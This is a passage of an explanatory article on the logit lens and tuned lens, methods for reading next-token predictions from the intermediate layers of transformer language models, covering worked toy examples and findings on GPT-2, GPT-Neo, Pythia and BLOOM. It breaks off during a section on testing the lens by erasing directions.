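# Reading next-token predictions from the intermediate layers of language models, and how architecture affects them

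## How a transformer predicts the next token and how an earlier layer can be read

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Most large language models are transformers, neural networks with a stack of similar layers. Each layer revises a list of numbers for every token in the text, and a final step converts the top layer's numbers into probabilities. Small transformers have about a dozen layers, the largest version of GPT-3 had 96, and some later models have more.

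The last step needs only a list of numbers of a certain length, and every layer produces a list of that length. Researchers can therefore apply it early, for example to the output of layer 6 in a 12-layer model, and obtain probabilities for the next token. In many models the result resembles a draft of the final prediction. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, use these drafts to follow how a prediction develops across layers, and engineers use them to save computation by stopping when the draft is good enough. In other models the resulting ranking of tokens bears little relation to the final output. The difference depends on the model's design and training.

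### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens. A common English word is usually a single token, but Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). An embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token, and the model starts every position in the text with the row for the token there. Many models also add a vector that encodes the position. The length of each row, d, is the width of the model. It was 512 in the original transformer of 2017 and can exceed ten thousand in large models.

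The vector at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. A layer does not compute the next hidden state from scratch. It computes two further vectors of width d, one in an attention module and one in a small feed-forward network, and adds them to the vector already there:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) the output of that layer's attention and m(ℓ) the output of its feed-forward network. Applied from the bottom of the stack, the formula makes any hidden state a plain sum:

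h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where h(0) is the starting vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. One consequence matters for everything that follows: whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until some later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this kind of clearing, among them neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions.

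The feed-forward network processes each position separately. It expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back to width d. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information from one position to another. It has several heads that run in parallel, and each head multiplies the hidden state at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each position it may draw on, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and converts these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to sum the values, and another matrix maps the result back to width d.

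Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where "it" could still mean the chicken or the road. An attention head processing "it" may put most of its weight on "chicken" and "road", so that their values enter the hidden state at "it".

In a model that generates text from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Each layer computes its own keys and values from the hidden states that enter it. A hidden state in an intermediate layer therefore influences the prediction at its own position through the layers above it, and it also affects every later position through the keys and values computed from it. A next-token prediction read from that state concerns only the state's own position.

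### From the last hidden state to probabilities

After the top layer, most current transformers normalize the hidden state once more. In layer normalization, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's d numbers from each number, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. The unembedding matrix has one row of d numbers per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the normalized state is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

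In a small example, the vocabulary has three tokens and the hidden state has two coordinates. The unembedding rows are (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "Rome" and (1, 1) for "the", and the final hidden state is (2, 0.5). The example omits normalization because layer normalization would turn any two-coordinate state with unequal entries into (1, −1) or (−1, 1) before applying the gain and offset. The logit for "Paris" is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0.5 = 4, and the same calculation gives 1 for "Rome" and 2.5 for "the". The exponentials of these logits are about 54.6, 2.7 and 12.2, which sum to about 69.5. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.79 for "Paris", 0.04 for "Rome" and 0.18 for "the".

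During training, the penalty at each position in the text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "Paris", the penalty in this example is 0.24. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, is e raised to the average of these penalties over a text. A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect model would have 1.

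### The same step at an earlier layer

Suppose the hidden state one layer below the top was (0.5, 1), and the top layer added (1.5, −0.5) to reach (2, 0.5). A researcher can also multiply the earlier state by the unembedding.

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit at earlier state (0.5, 1) | Probability | Logit at final state (2, 0.5) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.19 | 4 | 0.79 |
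| Rome | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.04 |
| the | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.31 | 2.5 | 0.18 |

One layer before the end, "Rome" has the highest logit. The top layer's contribution, multiplied by the same matrix, is 3 for "Paris", −1 for "Rome" and 1 for "the". Adding these to the earlier logits gives exactly the final ones, because the residual stream is a sum. An early readout is therefore a subtotal of the final logits, and it shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 as the logit lens.

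The final normalization divides each vector it receives by that vector's standard deviation, which differs from layer to layer, so the subtotals add up only after rescaling. The picture of a sum still holds with that correction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that for a single fixed input, normalization amounts to little more than a linear map and one scaling factor.

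Researchers often compare an early distribution with the final one using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of each token's final probability to its early one, weighted by the final probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For the two distributions in the table, it is about 0.93.

The unembedding matrix fits the hidden state at every layer because all layers take in and output vectors of the same width. This is a by-product of the design, since designers chose a common width so that they could stack layers freely and add each layer's output to the residual stream. But matching dimensions guarantee only that the multiplication has a result, not that the result is a meaningful prediction. Training compares the unembedding's output with the correct token only at the final layer. It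 adjusts lower layers only for their effect on that final output, so they can hold information in any form that later layers can convert.

The coordinates of a hidden state have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A hidden state's meaning depends on the matrices that act on it, and in ordinary training the unembedding acts only on the last hidden state.

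The content of the stream can be expected to change between layers, because the stream at each position begins as the embedding of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one. Jurafsky and Martin describe the lower layers as representing the current token and the highest layers as usually representing the next. Many models also have tied embeddings, meaning that the unembedding matrix is the transpose of the embedding matrix. In these models, the readout before the first layer scores each vocabulary token by how similar its embedding is to that of the current token. A vector is usually most similar to itself, so the lowest readouts can be expected to repeat the input.

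This need not happen with separate matrices, so a readout taken before the first layer depends on whether the model ties them. Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, which multiplies a token's embedding directly by the unembedding. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". The unembedding should therefore not be expected to undo the embedding, despite its name. Tied matrices cannot store such pairs faithfully without help from the layers, because the dot product of two embeddings is the same in either order, so "Obama" after "Barack" would get the same score as "Barack" after "Obama".

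### Three designs and their targets

The discussion so far applies to a model that predicts the next token at every position. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the same textbook, distinguish three common language model architectures, which differ in what the model is trained to do at each position.

A decoder-only model, such as GPT, Claude or Llama, has one stack of layers and processes text from left to right. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the target at every position is the next token, so a text of a thousand tokens supplies nearly a thousand training examples. All positions pass through the same layers and the same unembedding. This design is the most favorable for early readout because the residual stream at each position leads directly to a next-token prediction.

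In an encoder-only model, such as BERT, each position can draw on the text to its left and right. The model is trained to fill in hidden words from the words around them. Its output at a position is a guess about the word at that same position, and a readout from a middle layer would be an earlier guess about that word. Such models do not generate text and are mainly used to supply vectors for other tasks, such as classifying a review as positive or negative.

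An encoder-decoder model has two stacks. The encoder processes an input, such as a German sentence or a speech recording, and the decoder generates the output one token at a time. Decoder positions have next-token targets, as in a decoder-only model, but encoder positions do not. In the standard setup, the model never applies an unembedding to an encoder state, and training changes the encoder only through the effect its states have on the decoder's predictions. Encoder states affect the decoder through cross-attention, in which a decoder layer computes its queries from the decoder's own hidden states and its keys and values from the encoder's output.

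No residual stream connects the encoder to the decoder. The decoder's stream starts from the embeddings of the output tokens generated so far, and the encoder's information enters as attention output, after the decoder's own matrices have transformed it. The argument about subtotals therefore fails here, because no encoder state is part of the sum that the decoder converts into logits. The positions don't line up either, because the output can be much longer or shorter than the input. If a German sentence has nine tokens and its English translation has seven, the fourth encoder position has no particular English word to predict. The encoder and decoder often have the same width, and some models share one embedding matrix between them, so multiplying an encoder state by the decoder's unembedding matrix may still return a ranked list of tokens, but no part of training made that list a prediction.

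### Recoverable, aligned and used

When a researcher reports that a model "already has the answer" at layer 20, this can mean that the prediction is *recoverable*, *aligned* or *used* at that layer. A prediction is recoverable if some probe, a separate small model trained on the hidden states, can extract it from them. It is aligned if the model's own final normalization and unembedding produce it when applied to that layer's hidden states, with no further training. It is used if later layers depend on it, so that altering it at this layer would change what those layers compute.

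A prediction can be recoverable without being aligned. If the toy model has a third coordinate, where all three unembedding rows are zero, a middle layer's state could be (1, 1, 1) whenever the answer will be "Paris" and (1, 1, −1) whenever it will be "Rome". In both cases the unembedding would give all three tokens a logit of 2, and so a probability of one third each, but a probe that checks the sign of the third coordinate would always be right. A later layer could make the answer appear in the logits by adding the third coordinate to the first and subtracting it from the second. A layer that rotated the coordinates would create a similar mismatch. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings interact mostly with a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves room for such storage in real models. Any aligned prediction is recoverable, because the unembedding can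 itself serve as the probe.

A prediction can also be aligned without being used. Suppose a middle layer holds the two-coordinate state (2, 0.5), which gives "Paris" a probability of 0.79. The next layer cancels whatever is in those two coordinates and writes (0.5, 2) instead, using information that attention has brought from another position. The model then outputs "Rome", whatever the middle layer held there. Lincroft and colleagues likewise warn that in real readouts, later layers may overwrite the token that ranks first at layer 10. Unless a later layer actively cancels an aligned prediction, the residual stream carries it to the unembedding, where it counts toward the final logits even if no layer in between responds to it.

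A model can also use information that the readout does not rank first, as Lincroft and colleagues show in an experiment. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", their model predicted "Rome". They then took the layer-20 hidden state at the word "Tower" from a run on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and inserted it into the Colosseum run at the same layer, a technique called activation patching. The prediction changed to "Paris". Yet when the transplanted state was read through the unembedding, "France" ranked first and "Paris" only third, so a reader who looked only at the top token would have guessed the prediction wrong. This is a single demonstration, and because it transferred the whole vector, it does not show which part of the state changed the prediction.

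Finally, a probe can recover a prediction from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use it. For example, attention in the top layer computes its keys and values from the hidden states that enter that layer, so the state that leaves the top layer at "Tower" goes only to the unembedding, to predict the word right after "Tower". If a probe finds "Paris" in that state, the information is there, but it can no longer affect what the model predicts after "city of". Barez and colleagues describe the general problem that a state may contain leftovers from earlier processing which no later computation uses.

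Each property needs its own test. Checking alignment takes the least computation, a single matrix multiplication. The result of a recoverability test depends on the probe, because a flexible enough probe may compute the answer itself from other features of the state, or fit noise. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and checking how much better they do on the real labels than on control tasks, in which the researcher trains the probe on randomly assigned labels.

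To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to intervene. Besides patching, the researcher can erase the relevant direction w from a hidden state h, replacing h with h − (h·w / |w|²) w, and then let the remaining layers run. In the toy example, the direction (1, −1) separates "Paris" from "Rome". Erasing it from (2, 0.5) leaves (1.25, 1.25), which gives all three tokens a logit of 2.5. If a real model's output changes after such an erasure, that is evidence that the model uses the information, provided the erasure did not also damage other information. If the output stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the model does not use it, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same answer in another way.

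## GPT-2 read with its own output matrix

The logit lens first appeared in August 2020 in a post on LessWrong, an online forum. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied GPT-2's output step to its intermediate layers and plotted what came out. A reader later pointed out in the comments on *interpreting GPT* that a paper on BERT had arrived at essentially the same technique a few months earlier. For the hidden state h(ℓ) after layer ℓ, the readout is

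p(ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h(ℓ)))

where norm is the model's final normalization and W_U its unembedding matrix. Wang (2025), in *LogitLens4LLMs*, writes the method in this form and applies it to the newer Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, and *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) uses it to compare GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it.

### The 2020 observations

nostalgebraist used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, at the point where it introduces GPT-3 as an autoregressive language model with 175 billion parameters. Each plot is a grid with one column per token position and one row for every second layer. A cell contains the token that ranks first at that layer and position, so a column read from bottom to top is a prediction trajectory.

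The readouts approach the model's own final choice, whether or not that choice is right. GPT-2 splits "autoregressive" into "aut" and "oregressive". In the column for "aut", the early top guess is "oreceptor", which would complete the neuroscience term "autoreceptor", but later layers settle on the correct "oregressive". In the column for "175", the top token is "million" for a while and then a comma, although the text continues with "billion". After "GPT-3, an", early guesses include "enormous" and "massive", which are fair descriptions of GPT-3 but not the next word in the text.

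From bottom to top, the predictions in a column usually went from nonsense (such as "Garland") to words of the right part of speech or register, then to better guesses. Some columns lacked one of these stages. nostalgebraist also plotted the rank of the model's final top token at each layer, and the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one. That token was usually among the leading candidates by the middle layers, and the divergence shrank smoothly after the first layer.

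GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a readout taken before the first layer repeats the input token. After a single layer, the readout was already closer to the final distribution than to the input, and the input token almost never ranked first again. nostalgebraist had expected the resemblance to the input to fade gradually over the lower half of the layers. One commenter suggested that an embedding already amounts to a prediction of the next word from one word alone, and that the first layer improves it abruptly by bringing in hundreds of words of context.

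Two other readers objected to how nostalgebraist had measured the jump. KL divergence is not a distance, since it changes when the two distributions are swapped, so a large drop in divergence from the output does not imply an equally large move away from the input. When nostalgebraist measured divergence from the input instead, the jump was still there but far smaller. The input token no longer ranked first, but it often ranked in the hundreds or low thousands, ahead of most of the vocabulary, whereas a token placed at random would rank about 25,000th on average.

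GPT-2 can also copy a rare word from earlier in the text when that word ranks low in the readout through most of the layers. In one test, the text said that when people say plasma they sometimes mean a state of matter, and then began a second sentence with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low at that position until the last few layers. At its first occurrence, "plasma" had kept an unusually good rank through the layers above the input. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later layers can fetch them, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract did not follow this pattern. The plasma case is an exception to early convergence, and the plots cannot establish whether a probe could have recovered the prediction from earlier layers at the position where GPT-2 made it.

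### From readouts to refinement

nostalgebraist inferred that GPT-2 converts its input into a rough guess about the next token almost at once, and that the remaining layers refine this guess. (The post adds that a decoder-only model cannot hold on to its input indefinitely, because it must produce the next token by the top layer.) The argument combines a premise about the architecture, a premise about training and the observations above.

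Every layer adds to the residual stream. A layer that adds little leaves the state almost unchanged, which tends to keep successive layers in the same coordinates. This doesn't guarantee alignment, because layers could still rotate the coordinates, as nostalgebraist acknowledged.

The premise about training concerns weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If one layer makes a change of size 1 using weights of size 1, the penalty is 1. If ten layers each make a change of size 0.1 using weights of size 0.1, the total penalty is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Many small steps therefore incur a smaller penalty than one large step, so one would expect predictions to change gradually. The calculation assumes that a layer's effect is proportional to the size of its weights, which is only roughly true because of normalization. It also doesn't explain the jump at the first layer, as nostalgebraist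 acknowledged.

These premises, together with the observation that the readouts look like guesses and approach the final distribution, make it plausible that GPT-2's middle layers hold predictions in the output format. They do not establish that each layer refines the guess it receives. The residual stream is a running sum, so it approaches its total as the remaining terms run out, whatever those terms are. If each of ten layers added 0.4 to the logit for "Paris" regardless of what the other layers added, the readouts would improve steadily even though no layer had refined an earlier guess.

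The evidence from 2020 shows that predictions are *aligned*, and therefore *recoverable*, in many of GPT-2's middle and upper layers. Where the lowest layers give nonsense readouts, predictions are not aligned but may still be recoverable. Testing whether later layers *use* the early predictions requires intervening on the model, which nostalgebraist did not do. Barez and colleagues likewise describe the logit lens in general as correlational rather than causal. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" partly because hidden states probably also contain information that scores over tokens cannot express.

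Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) note in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the post gave examples of refinement but no overall figures. They studied GPT2-XL, the model nostalgebraist used, and three others. With the plain logit lens, most of the top-ranked tokens in early layers fell outside the thousand most frequent. About 98% of GPT-2's vocabulary does too, so tokens drawn at random would look much the same, and Gupta and colleagues concluded that these early readouts are hard to trust. They therefore measured revision with a trained lens. In Pythia-6.9B, common words such as "the" dominated the first layer's guesses, and almost 80% of those guesses had changed by the final layer.

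### What feed-forward layers add

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked at the individual additions that make up a prediction. A feed-forward network's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

m(ℓ) = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

where the vectors v are columns or rows of its second weight matrix and the coefficients c depend on the input. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 such vectors in each layer. Multiplying one of them by the unembedding gives every vocabulary token a score, as if the vector were a hidden state. If u is a token's unembedding row, the term cᵢvᵢ adds cᵢ(u·vᵢ) to that token's logit. With u·vᵢ = 0.5 and cᵢ = 2, for example, the logit rises by 1, and the token's odds against a token with a score of zero grow by a factor of about 2.7.

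The formula leaves out normalization. When Geva and colleagues normalized the vectors first, the 30 highest-scoring tokens still overlapped with those from the unnormalized vectors by 64.5% on average, compared with almost no overlap for random vectors.

To test whether the scores are meaningful, graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four of the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of ten vectors per layer. The top tokens for one GPT-2 vector included "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and those for another included "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds". The students assigned 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In WikiLM, a 16-layer decoder-only model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55% and 23%. A feed-forward layer's whole output was much harder to interpret than its separate terms. In GPT-2, only about 12% of the output's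 top tokens fitted a concept, excluding common words and punctuation.

A token can reach first place because layers raise its score or because they lower the scores of other tokens. Geva and colleagues compared the two mechanisms on 2,000 sentences, using a 24-layer GPT-2 and the ten largest terms in each layer. When the eventual prediction moved into first place for good, the strongest of these terms added 8.5 to its logit on average, and the mean over the ten was 1.3. When a leading token fell furthest behind, the mean over the ten was only 0.1, so the layer had hardly lowered its score, and other tokens had overtaken it. In the last few layers, though, some terms did strongly lower the leading token's score.

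Geva and colleagues also picked ten vectors that favored words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3 while GPT-2 continued 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. This is causal evidence that the vectors' vocabulary scores predict something about their effect on the output. It doesn't confirm refinement, because the residual stream can carry the added vectors directly to the unembedding without any response from later layers.

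### When the top token stops changing

Geva and colleagues define a saturation event as a layer's update that moves the model's final prediction into first place, where it stays through the last layer. For example, if a readout ranks "cow" first and "dog" third, and the next update puts "dog" first for the rest of the stack, that update is the saturation event for "dog". They located the saturation layer, where this event happens, for 10,000 examples in each model. The table groups their layer-by-layer percentages.

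| Where the top token becomes final | GPT-2, 24 layers | WikiLM, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the layers | 12% | 35% |
| Third quarter | 15% | 19% |
| Last quarter, before the top layer | 39% | 30% |
| Top layer | 34% | 15% |

In GPT-2, about one prediction in eight was final by the halfway point, and a third needed every layer. This qualifies the 2020 account of early convergence. A middle layer's distribution may be close to the final one and include the right token among its leading candidates, while later layers may still change how those candidates rank. The ranking matters for early exit, at least when the model always outputs its top-ranked token.

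Because predictions settled earlier in WikiLM, Geva and colleagues used it for a small early-exit test. They grouped similar feed-forward vectors into clusters and recorded which clusters were most active at each layer when saturation occurred there. For a new example, the rule stopped at the first layer whose active clusters were more like those recorded for saturation at that layer than those recorded for later saturation. The token read at that layer matched the full model's prediction in 94.1% of cases, and in those cases the rule skipped an average of 3.2 of the 16 layers, or 20%. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states did about as well, matching 94.4% of predictions and skipping 18.8% of layers. The test covered isolated predictions. In continuous generation, later positions also need keys and values from the skipped layers, and small errors can change all the text that follows.

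After the top token has settled, the lower ranks continue to change. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended the definition of saturation to these ranks. The k-th saturation layer is the one after which the token at rank k no longer changes. In one GPT2-XL example, "toy" was fixed in first place from layer 44 of 48, "ball" in second from layer 45 and "ribbon" in third from layer 46. Over 60,000 tokens of news text, the ranks tended to settle in order, starting with the first. Lioubashevski and colleagues take this as evidence against gradual refinement and propose that the model settles one rank at a time, switching abruptly to the next.

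In a control experiment on a GPT2-XL with random, untrained weights, the top places also tended to settle in order, down to the fourth. Random weights contain no information about which word comes next, so the architecture alone can produce this pattern, which makes it hard to accept as something GPT-2 has learned. A plausible reason is that the highest scores in a large random set tend to lie furthest apart, so small additions in late layers reorder the lower places more easily than the first.

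Lioubashevski and colleagues also tested their proposal by intervention, using 200 pairs of positions where GPT2-XL made the same prediction but settled on it at different layers. They took the hidden state from the position that settled earlier and inserted it into the run for the other. The prediction usually became final at the point of insertion if the state came from the saturation layer or above, but almost never if it came from below. This shows that later layers generally preserve a settled prediction when it is moved to another position. However, the setup explains part of the contrast, because the top token in a state from below the saturation layer is by definition not yet final.

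### Entropy across the layers

Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, reduce each layer's readout to a single number, its entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the toy model of the previous section, the readout one layer below the top gave "Rome" 0.51, "the" 0.31 and "Paris" 0.19, which has an entropy of 1.02. The final distribution, with 0.79 on "Paris", has an entropy of 0.62.

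Ali and colleagues call it expansion when a layer raises the entropy, spreading probability over more tokens, and pruning when a layer lowers it, concentrating probability on fewer. They define the candidates as the smallest set of tokens that together hold 60% of the probability. In the toy example, the candidates are "Rome" and "the" before the last layer and only "Paris" after it, so the last layer prunes. In four Llama and Gemma models, changes in entropy and changes in the number of candidates had rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88. Neighboring layers also shared many of their candidates, which supports describing them as a set that grows and shrinks.

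Nostalgebraist's description of refinement suggests mostly pruning. Ali and colleagues found this pattern in GPT models, whose readouts start with high entropy and gradually sharpen. In Llama models, by contrast, entropy is low in the first layers, rises to a long plateau and falls only near the end. They compared 12 decoder-only models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. When they plotted entropy against relative depth, so that layer 6 of 12 lined up with layer 12 of 24, models of different sizes in the same family followed similar curves. Ali and colleagues suggest that a larger model carries out the same sequence of expansion and pruning in finer steps.

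A simple classifier identified a model's family from these curves with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 98 out of 100. It identified the size class with a score of 96, so the curves of large and small models in the same family are similar but distinguishable. Curves from the same 12 models probably appeared in both the training and the test data. If so, the test provides little evidence about how well the family pattern would extend to a new model.

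Entropy also doesn't depend on which tokens are likely. If "Rome" and "Paris" swapped probabilities in the toy example, the entropy would stay the same. The low entropy in the early layers of Llama models may therefore reflect an early guess, or it may come from reading a state that is not yet in the output format. This format mismatch affects the logit lens more severely in some other model families.

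Ali and colleagues tested whether expansion and pruning layers matter for performance by skipping some of them while six Gemma and Llama models answered multiple-choice questions. In the Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping expansion layers also did more damage than skipping pruning layers, but in the instruction-tuned Gemma2-2B, skipping pruning layers did more. The comparison with randomly chosen layers does not account for depth. In Llama models, entropy rises mainly in the lower layers, so accuracy may have fallen because the skipped layer was an early one that all later processing depends on, regardless of its effect on the set of candidates.

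## GPT-Neo, Pythia and BLOOM read through trained translators

GPT-Neo is a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. Its design closely resembles GPT-2's, but the logit lens works much worse on it. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-Neo-2.7B part of the abstract of the 2017 transformer paper. They found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32, even with a modified logit lens that passes each hidden state through the model's last layer before the unembedding. nostalgebraist had tried this change after finding in 2021 that the plain version failed on GPT-Neo.

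BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience collaboration, and OPT 125M, the smallest of Meta's OPT models, fail differently. In more than half of their layers, the top token is often the input token. Both models have tied embeddings, which favor such repetition but cannot fully explain it, because GPT-2 also has tied embeddings and its readouts almost never repeat the input after the first layer.

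### Rotated coordinates

A hidden state can contain the right prediction in coordinates that the unembedding decodes incorrectly. The final state in the toy example was (2, 0.5), which gave "Paris" a probability of 0.79. Suppose a middle layer already holds this state rotated by 90 degrees, so that each (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Its state is then (−0.5, 2).

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit at (−0.5, 2) | Probability | Logit after rotating back | Probability |
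|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | −1 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.79 |
| Rome | (0, 2) | 4 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.04 |
| the | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.18 |

Decoding the middle-layer state directly gives "Rome" a probability of about 92%. Multiplying the state by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) undoes the rotation and returns (2, 0.5), which again predicts "Paris". A later layer could have the same effect by adding (2.5, −1.5). The prediction can therefore be recovered from the middle layer, although it is not aligned there.

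Belrose and colleagues looked for changes of coordinates between layers in Pythia, a suite of EleutherAI models with public training checkpoints. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Two coordinates with very high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the matrices from there on. Without these two, the matrices become steadily less similar as the distance between layers grows. The final layer's matrix often differs sharply from those just below it, which is a particular problem for the logit lens because the unembedding fits only the final layer. The drift is consistent with changing coordinates, but it doesn't prove that the layers hold the same content in rotated form, since new content would also change the covariance.

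### Bias toward some tokens

The logit lens also leaves out everything the later layers would have added. This can bias the readout unless those additions average to zero. Suppose the later layers of the toy model add (1, 0) for every text. Every early readout then gives a logit that is 2 too low for "Paris" and 1 too low for "the", while the logit for "Rome" is unaffected.

Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each layer's distribution over a lot of text and computing the KL divergence between the final layer's average and each earlier layer's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. At 4 bits, the final layer's average probability for a token is typically 16 times the earlier layer's, with tokens weighted by their final probability. For comparison, the average output of Pythia 160M differs from that of the much larger Pythia 12B by 0.0068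 bits.

Belrose and colleagues argue that a biased trajectory cannot represent a belief that responds to evidence, because a rational agent's beliefs should not change in a predictable direction. Anyone who knew the bias could win money by betting against the early layers' predictions.

### The tuned lens

Their remedy, the tuned lens, places a trained affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector) before the model's own output step:

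p(ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

The matrix A(ℓ) and the vector b(ℓ) form the translator for layer ℓ. The matrix can correct a change of coordinates, and the vector can supply the constant part of what later layers add. In the rotated example, the ideal A(ℓ) is the matrix that undoes the rotation, and b(ℓ) is zero.

Training leaves the language model frozen and adjusts the translator to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution. In the toy example this divergence is about 3.83 for the direct reading and zero after rotating back. The target does not depend on the actual next token in the text. If the text continues with "Rome", the target is still 0.79 for "Paris", 0.04 for "Rome" and 0.18 for "the". A lens trained on the actual next token could learn to predict better than the model by using information that the model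 does not use. Training the lens to match the model's output does not reward this.

Each translator begins as the identity, so the tuned lens starts as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65 million in total, and Belrose and colleagues trained a full set of translators in under an hour on eight GPUs. They kept the original unembedding because learning a new one for every layer required more training and often gave worse results. For the largest GPT-2, a translator matrix has about 2.6 million entries (1,600 × 1,600), while a new unembedding would have about 80 million.

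*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) applies the same recipe to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and other researchers have trained tuned lenses for Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers. The matrices grow with the square of the model's width, which makes them unwieldy for very large models. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) replace each matrix with the identity plus the product of two thin matrices, which cuts the number of trained parameters by up to 98.4%. They trained 482 such translators for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.3.

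### Perplexity, transfer and refinement

On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens. It also produced plausible predictions in the GPT-Neo layers where the logit lens had failed. In BLOOM 560M it lowered perplexity both with and without nostalgebraist's modification, which also passes the state through the model's last layer. Early layers remain the hardest to read. When Pettyjohn and colleagues trained thin translators for the 12-layer GPT-2, the KL divergence from the final output averaged 1.02 over the first four layers and was 0.04 at the last.

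Tuned-lens perplexity falls with depth, but this alone doesn't show that each layer refines a guess. In an image classifier that detects lines, then curves, then faces, a probe would also predict the label better from higher layers, even though the lines aren't an early guess at the label. A consistent format across layers would be better evidence, and Belrose and colleagues tested for one by applying each layer's translator to other layers. In Pythia 12B, the loss rose only modestly at nearby layers and more at distant ones. The increase tended to be smaller between layers with more similar covariance matrices (rank correlation −0.78). Neighboring layers thus share most of their format, while distant layers share less of it.

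A second experiment compared each layer's addition to the residual stream with the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss fastest. At every layer of Pythia 6.9B, the addition pointed at least slightly in that direction in 95% or more of cases. The cosine between the two never exceeded 0.05. That is far above what random vectors would give, but it means that at most 0.25% of the addition's squared length lies along that direction. So layers do move the residual stream toward a better prediction, but most of what they add has some other immediate effect. Belrose and colleagues also removed one layer at a time from this model, and only removing the first layer raised perplexity noticeably.

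Translators also work on fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained on. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

### Testing the lens by erasing directions

A low KL divergence shows that the lens can reproduce the output, but the lens might rely on parts of the state that the model ignores. To test this, Belrose and colleagues erased directions from the hidden state by replacing the state's component along each direction v with its average over a dataset. Setting the component to zero, as in the erasure formula given earlier, can also remove a constant offset that the model needs. The influence of v on the lens is the average KL divergence between the lens's outputs before and after the erasure.

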